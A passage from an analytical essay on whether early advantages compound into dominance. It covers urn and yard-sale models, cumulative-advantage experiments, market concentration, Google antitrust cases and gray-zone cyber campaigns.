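Some scholars argued in the 2000s that a milder form of balancing had begun. They called it soft balancing, and it included diplomatic efforts to restrain American policy. Critics replied that this was indistinguishable from ordinary diplomatic friction. Kaufman and colleagues share the worry that the concept has been stretched too far, because if every disagreement counts as balancing, nothing could count against the theory.

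The same disagreement continues in American policy debates. *Grand Strategy* (2024), from Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, contrasts people who consider American hegemony stable with those who think that pursuing it leads to overextension and provokes other powers to balance against the United States. China's military build-up and its closer cooperation with Russia give the second view some support. But no treaty obliges either country to defend the other, and their cooperation falls far short of the coalitions that fought Napoleon.

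America's allies are rearming too. In June 2025 NATO members agreed to aim to spend 5 per cent of national output on defence and related items by 2035. The United States had demanded the increase, and the main concern was Russia. Although the build-up looks like internal balancing, it would count as balancing against the United States only if the allies wanted the forces to resist Washington. Some may come to value the independence from Washington that these forces give them, even if it wasn't the original purpose.

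Rearmament can also make a country's neighbours fear it again. *Europe's Next Hegemon* (Fix, 2026) considers the dangers of German power, and opens with the French commander Ferdinand Foch's 1921 warning that another world war was inevitable if the present trend continued. Germany is far weaker than the United States, but it has land borders with nine countries. If its neighbours came to worry more about its army than about America's, that would fit the pattern described by Walt and by Levy and Thompson.

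## Can chance alone turn equals into one dominant actor?

Hui explains Qin's rise mainly by how well it governed. An actor can also dominate without superior skill, because luck alone can put one of many equals far ahead. The winner's record may then look exactly like a record of skill. How far ahead it gets depends on how much a lucky gain raises the chance of another.

### Luck that nothing reverses

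In 1931 the French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed that a firm's percentage growth doesn't depend on its size. In any year, a big firm is as likely as a small one to grow by 10 per cent, or to shrink by 5. This is the n = 1 case of the growth rule with luck added. The firms' shares would stay constant without luck, but luck spreads them apart because a firm that has a good year keeps the gain, and its later growth starts from that larger size.

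Suppose thousands of firms start out equal, and each firm's growth in a typical year is about 20 percentage points above or below the average. The largest 1 per cent of firms have about 9 per cent of the total after 25 years, 37 per cent after 100 years and 75 per cent after 225.

Gibrat's rule can produce extreme concentration, but a firm's lead doesn't compound, because the leader's growth prospects are no better than anyone else's. Given enough time, any two firms will keep overtaking each other. If small firms instead grow faster on average than large ones, the spread in firm sizes stops growing.

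### Drawing balls from an urn

In a Pólya urn, being ahead helps. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Each turn, someone draws a ball at random, then puts it back with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, and the chance of drawing red rises from 50 to 67 per cent. A second red raises it to 75 per cent. If the next ball is blue, the chance of red falls to 60 per cent.

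After 98 draws the urn holds 100 balls, and every split from 1 red and 99 blue to 99 red and 1 blue is equally likely. Although the two colours began as equals, there is a one-in-five chance that one of them ends up with more than 90 per cent of the balls in the long run.

Early draws largely determine the final shares. If an urn of 10 balls is evenly split, red's share will typically move another 15 percentage points up or down before it settles. In an evenly split urn of 10,000 balls, it will typically move half a percentage point.

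But an early lead doesn't grow on average. If red starts with 10 balls against 9, its expected share stays at 52.6 per cent, and it has a 59 per cent chance of finishing ahead.

The outcome changes if the chance of drawing a colour depends on its number of balls raised to a power α (alpha). This makes each draw a Tullock contest for one new ball, with α in place of γ. *Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion* describes how the long-run shares depend on α, and *Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback* gives the conditions for one colour to stay ahead:

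| Power α | Chance of red with 2 red and 1 blue | Long-run shares | Does one colour stay ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 59% | Half each | No, the lead keeps changing |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | 59% to 67% | Half each | Yes, eventually |
| 1 | 67% | Could settle anywhere | Yes, eventually |
| 2 | 80% | One colour has almost everything | Yes, and the other colour stops appearing |

For any α above 1, from some point on, one colour comes up in every draw. At α = 2, the first colour drawn has a 54 per cent chance of coming up in every later draw too. When α is between 1/2 and 1, one colour eventually takes a permanent lead, but its share still falls towards a half, so a lasting lead does not by itself show that an advantage compounds.

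Without luck, the side with 10 units always beat the side with 9 when growth rose with the square of size. In the urn at α = 2, a colour that starts with 10 balls against 9 has only about a 66 per cent chance of becoming the monopolist. The chance rises to about 90 per cent with 100 balls against 90, and to above 99.9 per cent with 1,000 against 900. *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* (Oliveira, 2018) proves more generally that a colour with more than half of a large number of balls will very probably keep its lead. The same relative lead is therefore much safer when each new gain is small compared with what the actors already hold.

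The urn also differs from a war because every ball is new, so red can gain balls without blue losing any. When rulers fought over a fixed number of provinces one at a time, a single ruler emerged even at γ below 1, because every gain came from a rival. Luck can therefore eliminate a rival more easily in a contest over existing resources than in one over new ones.

Newcomers can also keep a leader from dominating. In 1999 the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert modelled a growing network, such as the web, in which each new member links to existing ones with a probability proportional to the number of links each already has. This process, called preferential attachment, works like a Pólya urn that keeps gaining new colours. The earliest members usually end up with the most links, but even the best-connected member's share of all links shrinks towards zero as the network grows.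 If the probability rises more than proportionally with the number of existing links, one member can end up linked to nearly everyone.

### Fair bets that leave one owner

In 2002 the physicist Anirban Chakraborti proposed what is now called the yard-sale model, in which people repeatedly bet against each other in pairs. Each bet is fair, and the stake is a fraction of the poorer person's wealth, so nobody can lose everything in one bet. Even so, one person ends up with nearly all the wealth.

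Suppose two people start with 100 each and repeatedly bet 20 per cent of the poorer one's wealth on a coin toss. After the first toss, they have 120 and 80. The next stake is 16, so if the first winner loses, they have 104 and 96, and the first winner is still ahead although each has won once.

A win multiplies the poorer person's wealth by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8, so one of each leaves them with 96 per cent of what they had. Someone who starts with 10 against an opponent with 190 and wins ten of the next twenty bets will have only about 6.6. The bets are still fair in the sense that the poorer person's expected wealth stays at 10, but that average combines a 5 per cent chance of ending up with nearly everything and a 95 per cent chance of ending up with almost nothing.

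A small amount of redistribution prevents this. *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition* (2015) adds a wealth tax at rate τ and divides the proceeds equally. With W as total wealth and N people, someone with wealth w gains τ(W/N − w) per unit of time. In the two-person example, a tax of 1 per cent per bet gives the person with 10 a net 0.9. If they win half their bets, betting costs them only about 0.2 each time, so they recover. Any tax rate above zero prevents one person from taking everything, because the stakes shrink as a person gets poorer but the payment from the tax doesn't.

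Redistribution has to be stronger if richer people also win more than half of their bets. *The Nonuniversality of Wealth Distribution Tails Near Wealth Condensation Criticality* (2020) describes a version with one parameter for redistribution and another for this "wealth-attained advantage". One person ends up with a substantial fraction of all wealth if the advantage parameter is larger, but nobody does if the redistribution parameter is larger.

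The oligarch's long-run share of wealth is one minus the ratio of redistribution to advantage. If redistribution is three quarters as strong as the advantage, the oligarch ends up with a quarter of all wealth. *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange* (2016) shows that this share follows a logistic curve, so its growth feeds on itself at first, then levels off before the oligarch owns everything. A related 2019 model that allows for debt closely fitted American wealth data from 1989 to 2016, but a good fit doesn't show that wealth became concentrated in this way.

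### Why records can't separate luck from talent

Reinforced luck can produce the same records as talent. *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* (Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt, 2025) compares the Pólya urn with a process in which past results don't affect later ones. In that process, each actor has a fixed probability of success, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Both processes produce any given sequence of results with the same probability, so no statistical test can tell which one produced a set of records.

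Any set of records that differences in talent could explain can provably also be explained by luck and reinforcement alone, and the reverse is true as well. One explanation may be simpler or more plausible, but we can't tell from the records alone which is correct. One way around this is to give some people an advantage at random and see what happens to them.

### Eight versions of the same market

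*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero.

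Success was more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently, and a song's success varied between worlds. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment that listed the songs by popularity instead of in random order. The best songs, judged by the independent choices, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

Two years later, Salganik and Watts reversed the songs' popularity rankings to see whether people would follow false information. *Leading the Herd Astray*, which involved 12,207 participants, found that false popularity became real over time for most songs, but the most appealing songs eventually recovered. A 2022 reanalysis of the original experiment also found that as downloads accumulated, they matched the songs' appeal more closely. People's own tastes evidently limited how much early luck could affect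 a song's popularity.

AI systems seem to follow each other more than people do. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 168,480 AI agents based on 13 language models. Seeing earlier recommendations moved the agents' choices away from independent choices about nine times as far as it moved people's when the songs were in random order, and four times as far when they were ranked by popularity. The first 30 agents' choices usually predicted a song's later success better than its appeal did. Models with higher scores on general tests were less susceptible, and GPT-5 came close to the human result in the ranked version. The comparison with people is rough because the agents read lyrics instead of hearing the music.

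When AI agents concentrate on the same options, much of the concentration can come from shared preferences. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (Chupilkin, 2026), 1,000 agents chose which of 114 economics papers to read. Agents that could see earlier choices concentrated on fewer papers, but the overall ranking was nearly the same as for agents that chose independently. A paper that was 10 percentage points more popular than expected among the first ten agents in a group was only about 3 points more popular among the rest. In a separate test with groups of ten agents, random papers were given five initial selections, a large head start in groups that small. This raised the rate at which agents chose them from 14 to 60 per cent.

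### Do bigger boosts lead to bigger success?

In 2014 the sociologist Arnout van de Rijt and three colleagues gave random boosts to people on four real websites. *Success breeds success up to a point* (Healy, 2014) describes the results. On the fundraising site Kickstarter, the researchers chose 200 new, unfunded projects and donated to 100 of them. Of the projects they supported, 70 per cent attracted further donations, compared with 39 per cent of the others. The average number of later donations rose from 1.11 to 2.49.

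Researchers rated some of 305 new reviews on the review site Epinions "very helpful", which raised the number of later positive ratings from 11.4 to 14.9. Wikipedia editors who received an award from the researchers later received more awards from other editors. Adding a dozen signatures to new petitions at Change.org had a weaker effect, which could have been due to chance.

The team then varied the size of the boost on Kickstarter:

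| Donors provided by the researchers | Share of the funding goal | Projects that attracted another donor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 32% |
| One | 1% | 74% |
| Four | 4% | 87% |

Larger boosts did not produce proportionally larger success. The first donor added 42 percentage points, and the next three together added only 13, an increase small enough to be due to chance. This comparison slightly understates the effect of the larger boost, because the percentage can't go above 100. If donations arrived independently and all the projects were alike, the rise from 74 to 87 per cent would mean donations came in about one and a half times as fast. Proportional reinforcement would have made them come in four times as fast.

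Yong (2014), in *On Privilege and Luck, or Why Success Breeds Success*, reports a similar pattern on Epinions, where four "very helpful" ratings had little more effect than one. A boost may work mostly by showing that somebody takes a project seriously, and one supporter is enough to show that.

van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016), in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, went back to Change.org with 400 petitions of their own, which started with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures. Leaving out people who signed several of the petitions, the average number of new signatures rose from 0.47 with the smallest boost to 0.81 with the largest. The effect was real but tiny, since it took about 150 initial signatures to produce one more. A campaign can't sustain itself that way, because each supporter would have to bring in at least one other. The experiment tested only the effect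 of seeing a higher count, though. Real supporters also tell their friends, and a popular petition can reach the site's home page.

### Narrowly won grants

The sociologist Robert Merton used the term "Matthew effect", after a passage in the Gospel of Matthew, for the tendency of scientific success to bring more success. Research grants provide a good test, because applicants just above and just below a funding cutoff are nearly equal in quality.

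Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, followed applicants for a Dutch early-career grant worth €250,000. Of those who narrowly won, 26 per cent later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10 per cent of those who narrowly lost. Excluding the first grant, the winners had received on average €40,000 more than the losers after four years and €180,000 more after eight. The winners were also more likely to become full professors (28 against 19 per cent).

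The grant didn't lead the winners to publish more or get more citations, so better research doesn't seem to explain their later success. Part of the explanation is that fewer losers applied for a mid-career grant, 40 per cent compared with 59 per cent of the winners. If the losers had applied as often as the winners, with the same success rate per application, about 15 per cent would have won one, which would close roughly a third of the gap.

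The effect may be smaller elsewhere. Across 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America, 20 per cent of narrow winners and 18 per cent of narrow losers won a later grant, a difference that could be due to chance. Previous winners were again more likely to apply. In Britain, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found that early grants led to more research income later, but made no other difference to academic output across the whole sample. However, women who won grants later had more citations and influence than women who didn't.

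### How strong is the reinforcement?

Reinforcement in an urn model produces a single dominant actor only if α is above 1, meaning that a leader's rate of success grows faster than its lead. The experiments mostly suggest weaker reinforcement. The extra Kickstarter donations and Epinions ratings had diminishing returns, and the effect of petition signatures was negligible. Gelastopoulos and colleagues note that the Dutch winners brought in later funding at roughly twice the losers' rate, a ratio that stayed about the same over time. The gap in euros kept growing but the winners' share of later funding didn't, which is what happens at α = 1.

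Luck can therefore create large and lasting differences between equals, but these experiments give little reason to expect luck alone to produce a monopoly. One might emerge if a rule hides everything except the leader, or if the winners of contests take what the losers already have. Network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it, could also push α above 1.

Most of the experiments were short and had small stakes. The sociologist Duncan Watts, who helped run the music experiment, told Yong that the websites in the 2014 study were simple compared with careers or financial markets, where researchers can't ethically hand out advantages at random. Nobody has run such an experiment on states.

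### What happens if we study only winners

Survivorship bias, which means drawing conclusions only from the cases that lasted, makes advantages look more self-reinforcing than they are. In the earlier example of a state that fights four neighbours in turn, every state that wins all four fights ends with 11 units, whatever the value of γ. A historian who studied only these survivors would find the same record of growth at γ = 2, where such campaigns produce a net gain on average, as at γ = 0.5, where they don't.

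The bias can also make failure look useful. *Early-career setback and future career impact* considers whether an early failure helps or harms a scientist's later work. If less determined researchers leave after a failure, those who remain may do better than average even if they learned nothing from it.

Survivors also tend to have things in common that look like causes. Some songs that were hits in one of the eight music worlds did badly in others with the same kind of listeners, so the qualities people seemed to like in a song can't fully explain why it became a hit. Qin's reforms are a better explanation of its success than those qualities are of a hit, because the reforms came before the victories. But Wu and Wei also had runs of early victories and then lost what they had gained, so a history of Qin alone would give the false impression that a state with such a run naturally keeps growing.

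## Do market leaders pull away from their rivals?

A firm that gets ahead, through luck or a better product, may keep growing because size helps it. Markets are a good place to check how often this happens because governments record firms' sales across hundreds of industries. In the urn model, one colour took over only when its rate of success grew faster than its lead. Several advantages of size can have that effect in a market, but most weaken as firms grow.

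### How size helps, and when it stops helping

Network effects are one such advantage. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article, gives the example of a railway, which benefits more from a track gauge when more of the connecting railways use it.

Network effects can be strong at first and weak later. Suppose two taxi apps compete in a city, and the average wait in minutes is 60 divided by the number of free drivers:

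| Leader's drivers | Rival's drivers | Leader's wait | Rival's wait | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 6 minutes | 12 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 40 | 20 | 90 seconds | 3 minutes | 90 seconds |
| 200 | 100 | 18 seconds | 36 seconds | 18 seconds |

If one ride-hailing app has 10 drivers and its rival has 5, passengers have a good reason to prefer the larger app, and drivers follow the passengers. If the numbers are 200 and 100, few people would notice the difference, so the rival can compete by charging slightly lower fares. Drivers and passengers can also use both apps, which further weakens the leader's advantage. Messaging apps are harder to challenge because users want to reach particular people, but a rival can still start by winning over one group of friends or one country.

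Large firms often have lower unit costs because they spread fixed costs over more sales. If a program costs $100 million to write and $10 a copy to supply, a firm that sells 10 million copies spends $20 a copy, and a rival that sells 5 million spends $30. If both sell ten times as many, their costs fall to $11 and $12, so the leader's advantage shrinks from $10 a copy to $1. The leader can keep its advantage longer if it keeps finding expensive improvements that smaller firms can't afford. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, mention Walmart's investments in tracking its supplies and stock.

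Firms also learn by doing. In many industries, unit costs fall by a fairly steady percentage each time a firm's total past output doubles. If the figure is 20 per cent, a firm that has made 2 million units has costs 20 per cent below those of a rival that has made 1 million. But if each then makes another 8 million, the gap falls to about 3 per cent. It shrinks faster if the rival hires the leader's engineers or copies its methods.

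A leader can reinvest its profits in research, advertising or new factories. If every firm earns the same return on what it reinvests, market shares stay the same, as with the two savers who earn the same interest. The leader pulls away only if it has better projects or if its rivals can't raise money, but investors are often keen to fund a promising challenger.

More customers also provide more data, which can improve a product and attract more customers. In many kinds of estimate, the error falls with the square root of the amount of data, so a firm with four times as much data as its rival has half the error. That difference matters much more if the errors are 10 and 20 per cent than if they are 0.1 and 0.2 per cent. More data about rare cases stays useful for longer. Firms can also use data to keep customers from leaving. Bessen (2023) thinks financial start-ups haven't disrupted banking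 partly because large banks make it difficult for customers to transfer their data.

Finally, some firms control a channel that others need to reach customers, such as an app store or an online marketplace. The owner can charge its rivals a fee, show its own products first and watch what sells. But high fees give other firms a reason to look for another way to reach customers, and a new kind of device may make the channel unimportant.

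### Lock-in and its critics

The economist Brian Arthur argued that early luck could decide which technology an entire market uses. In a simplified version of his model, people choose between technologies A and B one at a time, in random order. Half prefer A by 2 points and half prefer B by 2 points. Each person who adopts a technology makes it worth 0.1 points more to everyone who chooses later.

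At first everyone picks their favourite, and the lead moves back and forth by chance. But once either technology is 21 adopters ahead, its larger network gives it a 2.1-point advantage, so even people who would otherwise prefer its rival choose it. This happens after 441 choices on average, and every later adopter chooses the leader. Arthur (1989) showed in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that the winner is not necessarily the more efficient technology, and that standard taxes or subsidies may not easily dislodge it.

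Lock-in requires the benefit of a larger network to keep growing until it outweighs a preference for the rival technology. If the benefit stopped growing at 1.5 points, it could never outweigh a 2-point preference, and both technologies would survive.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis are Arthur's best-known critics. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they examined the popular story that the QWERTY keyboard beat a faster layout, designed by August Dvorak, only because typists had already learned QWERTY. They found little reliable evidence that Dvorak's layout was faster and noted that Dvorak himself seemed to have been involved in the US Navy study that favoured it.

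They also set a strict standard for what should count as harmful lock-in. According to an encyclopedia entry hosted by FindLaw, a better alternative must exist, people must know about it, and switching must not cost much. Few cases meet this standard, because anyone who knew of such an alternative could make money by organising the switch.

The standard is useful for judging whether a market has failed, but less useful for judging whether a leader is safe. If switching is expensive, customers may stay with the leader for decades without anyone making a mistake. Liebowitz and Margolis's later book, *Winners, Losers & Microsoft* (1999), is more relevant here. They found that one program usually had most of the market for spreadsheets or word processors, but lost it fairly quickly when a rival got better reviews. Lotus 1-2-3 lost the spreadsheet market to Excel in this way, and the market stayed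 concentrated under the new leader.

### Does the leader or the follower invest more?

Even if size gives a firm no direct advantage, the leader may pull away because it has more reason to invest. Economists call this increasing dominance.

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery gave an influential argument in 1982 that market leaders do pull away. Suppose a monopolist earns 100 a year, and a newcomer could enter the market if it had a patent, after which each firm would earn 30. The patent is worth 30 a year to the newcomer, but the monopolist would pay up to 70 a year to keep its monopoly. It may therefore buy the patent and never use it.

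In 1993 Christopher Budd, Christopher Harris and John Vickers studied a long race between two firms. They found that the gap between the firms tends to move in whichever direction raises their combined profits, although other forces can work against this. Two made-up markets show why:

| Market | Profits when level | Profits when one is ahead | Leader's gain from pulling ahead | Follower's loss |
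|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar products, fierce price competition | 30 and 30 | 80 and 10 | 50 | 20 |
| Different products, loyal customers | 45 and 45 | 60 and 20 | 15 | 25 |

When rivals sell similar products, the leader gains more by pulling ahead than the follower loses, so the leader tries harder. But if customers are loyal, the follower has more at stake and tends to catch up.

Susan Athey and Armin Schmutzler (2001) found that leaders pull further ahead of their rivals in many standard models of competition. A firm that sells 60 units gains 60 from cutting its unit cost by 1, while a firm that sells 40 gains only 40. The leader therefore invests more, wins more customers and has even more reason to invest next time. The lead can stop growing if the leader has already made the easy improvements or if followers can copy them cheaply.

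Jennifer Reinganum (1983) showed that the challenger may invest more when nobody knows how soon research will succeed. Suppose the leader's product earns 100 a year, and a new product would earn 150 and make the old one worthless. The leader would lose its income if the challenger won, but until one of them succeeds, the leader still earns 100 a year and the challenger earns nothing. The challenger therefore has more reason to hurry. Gilbert and Newbery's monopolist had no such reason to wait, because the patent was already for sale and somebody was certain to get it.

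These models suggest that leaders should win most small improvements, while challengers have a better chance with inventions that replace the leader's product. The threat of a challenger can also make a leader invest sooner. *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (2015) models two unequal firms and finds that the risk of a rival moving first can make one of them invest earlier than it otherwise would.

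Two firms can also become more different without either taking the whole market. *Pricing AI Model Accuracy* (2025) considers two sellers of AI systems, one of which misses fewer real cases while the other raises fewer false alarms. Each does best by improving where it is already ahead, because catching up where it is behind would make the products more alike and push prices down.

### Superstar firms and the dispute over markups

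Autor and colleagues studied American census data for 1982 to 2012 and found that sales had shifted towards the most productive firms in each industry, which they call superstar firms. In retail industries, the share of sales going to the four largest firms rose by an average of 2.3 percentage points every five years, or about 14 points in all. In manufacturing it rose by about 6 points.

They doubt that weak competition law was the main cause. Productivity and innovation grew faster in the industries that became more concentrated, and the trends were similar in Europe, where regulators had been tougher on large firms. Superstar firms also tended to specialise. The largest firm in an industry operated in 13 other industries on average in 1982, but in fewer than nine by 2012. Companies such as Amazon that come to dominate several industries are exceptions.

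A firm's markup, or how far its price exceeds the cost of making one more unit, is a rough measure of its power over customers. *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) estimated that the average American markup rose from 21 per cent in 1980 to 61 per cent in 2016. The median didn't change, so a minority of firms with very high markups drove the increase.

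Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026) dispute this in a comment on the article. They found that its code had dropped 27 per cent of the available observations, which the article didn't mention. When they restored the missing data and left out finance and insurance, the average markup rose only from just below 30 per cent in the mid-1980s to about 35 per cent in 2016. Leaving out finance was reasonable because the method counts banks' interest income as sales but usually ignores their interest costs. For example, it gives the mortgage company Fannie Mae a markup of 2,130 per cent in 2016.

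De Loecker and colleagues replied that unusual drug companies explained the different result. Benkard and colleagues then removed the whole drug industry and got much the same answer, so the claim of a dramatic, economy-wide rise still seems to be in doubt.

Both sides still find that sales moved towards firms with higher markups, but in the restored data, existing firms' own markups fell on average. A firm can evidently win a larger share of the market without gaining more power over its existing customers.

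### Is concentration still rising?

Whether market leaders seem to pull away from their rivals depends on how researchers average across industries. The Federal Reserve (2023) gave more weight to industries with larger sales, and found that between 1997 and 2017 the top four firms' average share rose by 18.9 percentage points in retail, 9 points in finance and 1.5 points in manufacturing, but fell by 5.4 points in health care. American Action Forum's *Are Monopolies Really a Growing Feature of the U.S. Economy?* reports an average share across all industries of 35 per cent in 2002 and 34.7 per cent in 2022. This average appears to weight all industries equally, and it starts five years later than the Federal Reserve's.

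The newest census data also show little overall change. ITIF's *Still Insignificant* (2025), from a think tank that opposes a broad campaign to break up large companies, puts the average top-four share at 34.3 per cent in 2017 and 34.6 per cent in 2022. The median fell from 32 to 30.6 per cent.

ITIF's data allow a rough test of whether dominance compounds. The industries that were most concentrated in 2017 were slightly more likely to become less concentrated than more, the opposite of what we'd expect if dominance usually compounded. In 113 industries, the top four firms had at least 60 per cent of sales in 2017. Their share rose by 10 points or more in only eight of these industries, and fell by that much in 12. Some of this is because shares can't exceed 100 per cent, so a share of 95 per cent can't rise by 10 points. The main exception among advanced industries was web search and related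 services, where the top four firms' share rose by more than 35 points.

The rise is much clearer over a longer period. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, found that large firms had become steadily more important in the American economy for a century. According to Chicago Booth's account of their figures, the largest 0.1 per cent of companies increased their share of corporate assets from 47 per cent in the 1930s to 88 per cent.

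### How long leaders last

The largest firms' share can grow even as the firms at the top change. *Superstar Firms through the Generations* (Ma, Pugsley and Zimmermann, 2024) compared *Fortune* magazine's lists of the largest American industrial companies in 1955 and 2018. Only 21 per cent of the companies from 1955 were still on the list in 2018, and another 21 per cent survived as parts of companies that had bought them.

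Yet many of the newcomers to the list were old companies. Of the 388 industrial companies on the 2018 list, 137 dated from the 1880s to the 1910s, but only 45 of those had been among the top 388 in 1955. Ma and colleagues think the generation founded around 1900 gained a lasting advantage by adopting large-scale production early and then learning from experience. Much of the rise and fall of individual firms was due to luck. The researchers found no such generation in retail, where newer chains kept replacing older ones.

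Leaders have become harder to displace since 2000. EnterpriseAM reports the economist James Bessen as saying that a firm's chance of dropping out of its industry's top four within four years has fallen from over 20 per cent to around 10 per cent. If those rates stayed constant, the time it takes for half of top-four firms to lose their place would rise from about 12 years to about 26. Bessen and colleagues find that displacement had become more common for several decades before 2000, so there is no long-run trend towards permanent leaders. They link the recent decline to leading firms' heavy spending on software for their own use.

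Findings from other measures are mixed. An OECD study of 15 European countries, *Some Facts on Business Dynamism Among Market Leaders*, found that leaders were about as open to challenge in 2019 as in 2000, with some signs of decline. ARF's *Key Elements of Long Term Market Leadership* summarises research on leading brands in 125 product categories from 1921 to 2010. Half of these brands lost the lead within 12 to 52 years, depending on the period and type of product, and very rarely regained it. Brand leadership became less persistent in more recent periods, the opposite of Bessen's finding for firms, but a company can lose with one brand and win with another.

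### Google and MySpace

Google entered search after AltaVista, HotBot and Lycos. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, attributes its early success to a clean interface and excellent results. Users could switch by typing a different address, so the older firms had little protection from a better product.

Google then strengthened its protection against rivals. By 2020 it handled nearly 90 per cent of American searches, which gave it more data on what people click, especially for rare queries. In 2021 it also paid Apple and other companies more than $26 billion, largely to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. Advertising profits paid for these deals, which brought in more searches on which it could sell advertising.

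MySpace lost its lead despite its large network. It was the leading American social network when News Corporation bought its parent company for $580 million in 2005. Facebook started at a single university, where even a small network was useful because the students already knew each other, and then spread from campus to campus. It overtook MySpace in American visitors in 2009. Each person who left MySpace gave their friends less reason to stay, so the network effect that had helped it grow also sped up its decline. News Corporation sold MySpace in 2011 for about $35 million.

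### Courts, new entrants and new technology

Competition law lets a government act against a market leader on behalf of customers and small rivals, who then don't have to organise a coalition themselves. American law allows a firm to have a monopoly but forbids unfair methods of getting or keeping one. Courts found that Google had used such methods in search and in the technology behind online advertising.

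In September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema refused to break up Google's advertising business, but the Department of Justice (2026) called her order substantial relief. Google runs both an exchange where advertisers bid for space and the software that many websites use to sell that space, and it had illegally tied the two. The exchange must now send live bids to competing software, and Google must share data and stop favouring itself in the bidding. Google keeps both products, but websites should be able to reach advertisers on its exchange without using its software.

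Vaheesan, whose employer supported the government in court, thinks the order leaves Google with its most dangerous competitive weapons. A judge in the search case had also declined to break up the company and let it keep paying for default positions. State governments have appealed, arguing that Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct," according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. If the states are right, the search order slows but doesn't stop the cycle in which Google's profits buy default positions and those positions bring in more profit.

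The law is also slow. The government sued Google over search in October 2020, and six years later both sides were still asking for a date to argue their appeals. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts three failures in three attempts to break up large technology companies. The government lost the third case, against Facebook's owner, Meta, largely because the judge thought TikTok and YouTube were now serious competitors. By the time a court decides what to do about a leader, new entrants may have weakened it, or its smaller rivals may have disappeared.

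New technology can hurt a market leader more than a lawsuit can because it can make the leader's old strengths less relevant. That gives challengers an opening, though the leader may still win. ITIF thinks chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude have probably started to take business from search engines since the 2022 census. Google could respond by putting AI into its own search results, and it has the money and users to do so.

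### What market power doesn't buy

A dominant firm can raise prices, set terms for suppliers and shut some competitors out. But it can't tax people, pass laws or command the police, and a government can usually fine it, regulate it or split it up. In 1911 the US Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil, which had once refined about 90 per cent of American oil. Even a 90 per cent market share falls far short of control in the sense used here, because those who could reverse the firm's decisions are mostly outside the market.

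Firms can spend their profits on political influence, and the first dollars sometimes buy a great deal. Raquel Alexander, Stephen Mazza and Susan Scholz (2009) estimated that companies lobbying for a one-off American tax break in 2004 saved more than $220 for every dollar they spent on lobbying. That narrow tax break benefited a few companies at a small cost to each taxpayer. A firm that spent a thousand times as much to stop all regulation of its industry would probably get a lower return per dollar, because rival firms, unions and voters would oppose it.

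The East India Company gained much more power than any modern firm. It governed and taxed large parts of India, and its army was bigger than Britain's. But it operated under a charter from Parliament, which had taken away its trading monopolies by the 1830s. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, Parliament transferred the company's territory and army to the Crown.

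## Do gray-zone and cyber gains add up?

States also compete in the gray zone, meaning through hostile or coercive action kept below the level that would bring a military response. A government might use coast guard ships to crowd out a neighbour's fishing boats, or break into its computers. *Mastering the Gray Zone* (2015), by the political scientist Michael Mazarr, describes states that pursue large political aims gradually, through many such moves, because they want to change the existing order without going to war. This is close to salami tactics, though the gains need not be territory.

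Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett make a similar claim about hacking, which they call cyber persistence theory. They start from the idea that computer networks keep states in "constant contact", in Lawfare's words, so there is always another weakness to exploit. Threats don't stop this, because nobody believes a state will go to war over stolen files. A state therefore has to keep finding weaknesses before its opponents do. In *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative*, published in The National Interest, they write that Russia, China, North Korea and Iran have operated this way for years "for cumulative gain". The United States began adopting the approach in 2018.

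Fischerkeller (2023), in War on the Rocks, describes these campaigns as a series of faits accomplis, limited gains that one side takes without permission, betting that the other will let them go. He gives the example of China's theft of US government personnel records, which came to light in 2015 and covered more than 20 million people. China kept the data, and the United States chose not to escalate.

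IDA, the American research institute where Fischerkeller works, points out that threats seem to deter cyber operations as damaging as an armed attack, while smaller operations keep growing in scale and scope. Their growth is good evidence that attackers think them worth the effort, but weaker evidence that the gains build on each other.

### Adding and multiplying

Suppose a state carries out 100 operations and gains one unit from the first. If every operation yields the same amount, the total is 100. If each yields 2 per cent more than the one before, the total is 312. If each yields 2 per cent less, the total is 43, and it would never exceed 50 however many more operations the state carried out.

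All three cases can be called "cumulative," but the gains compound only in the second. The gain from the stolen personnel records would compound if the records helped China recruit officials who could supply more secrets. Otherwise it is a single gain that loses value as the people in the records change jobs and retire.

### What hackers can achieve

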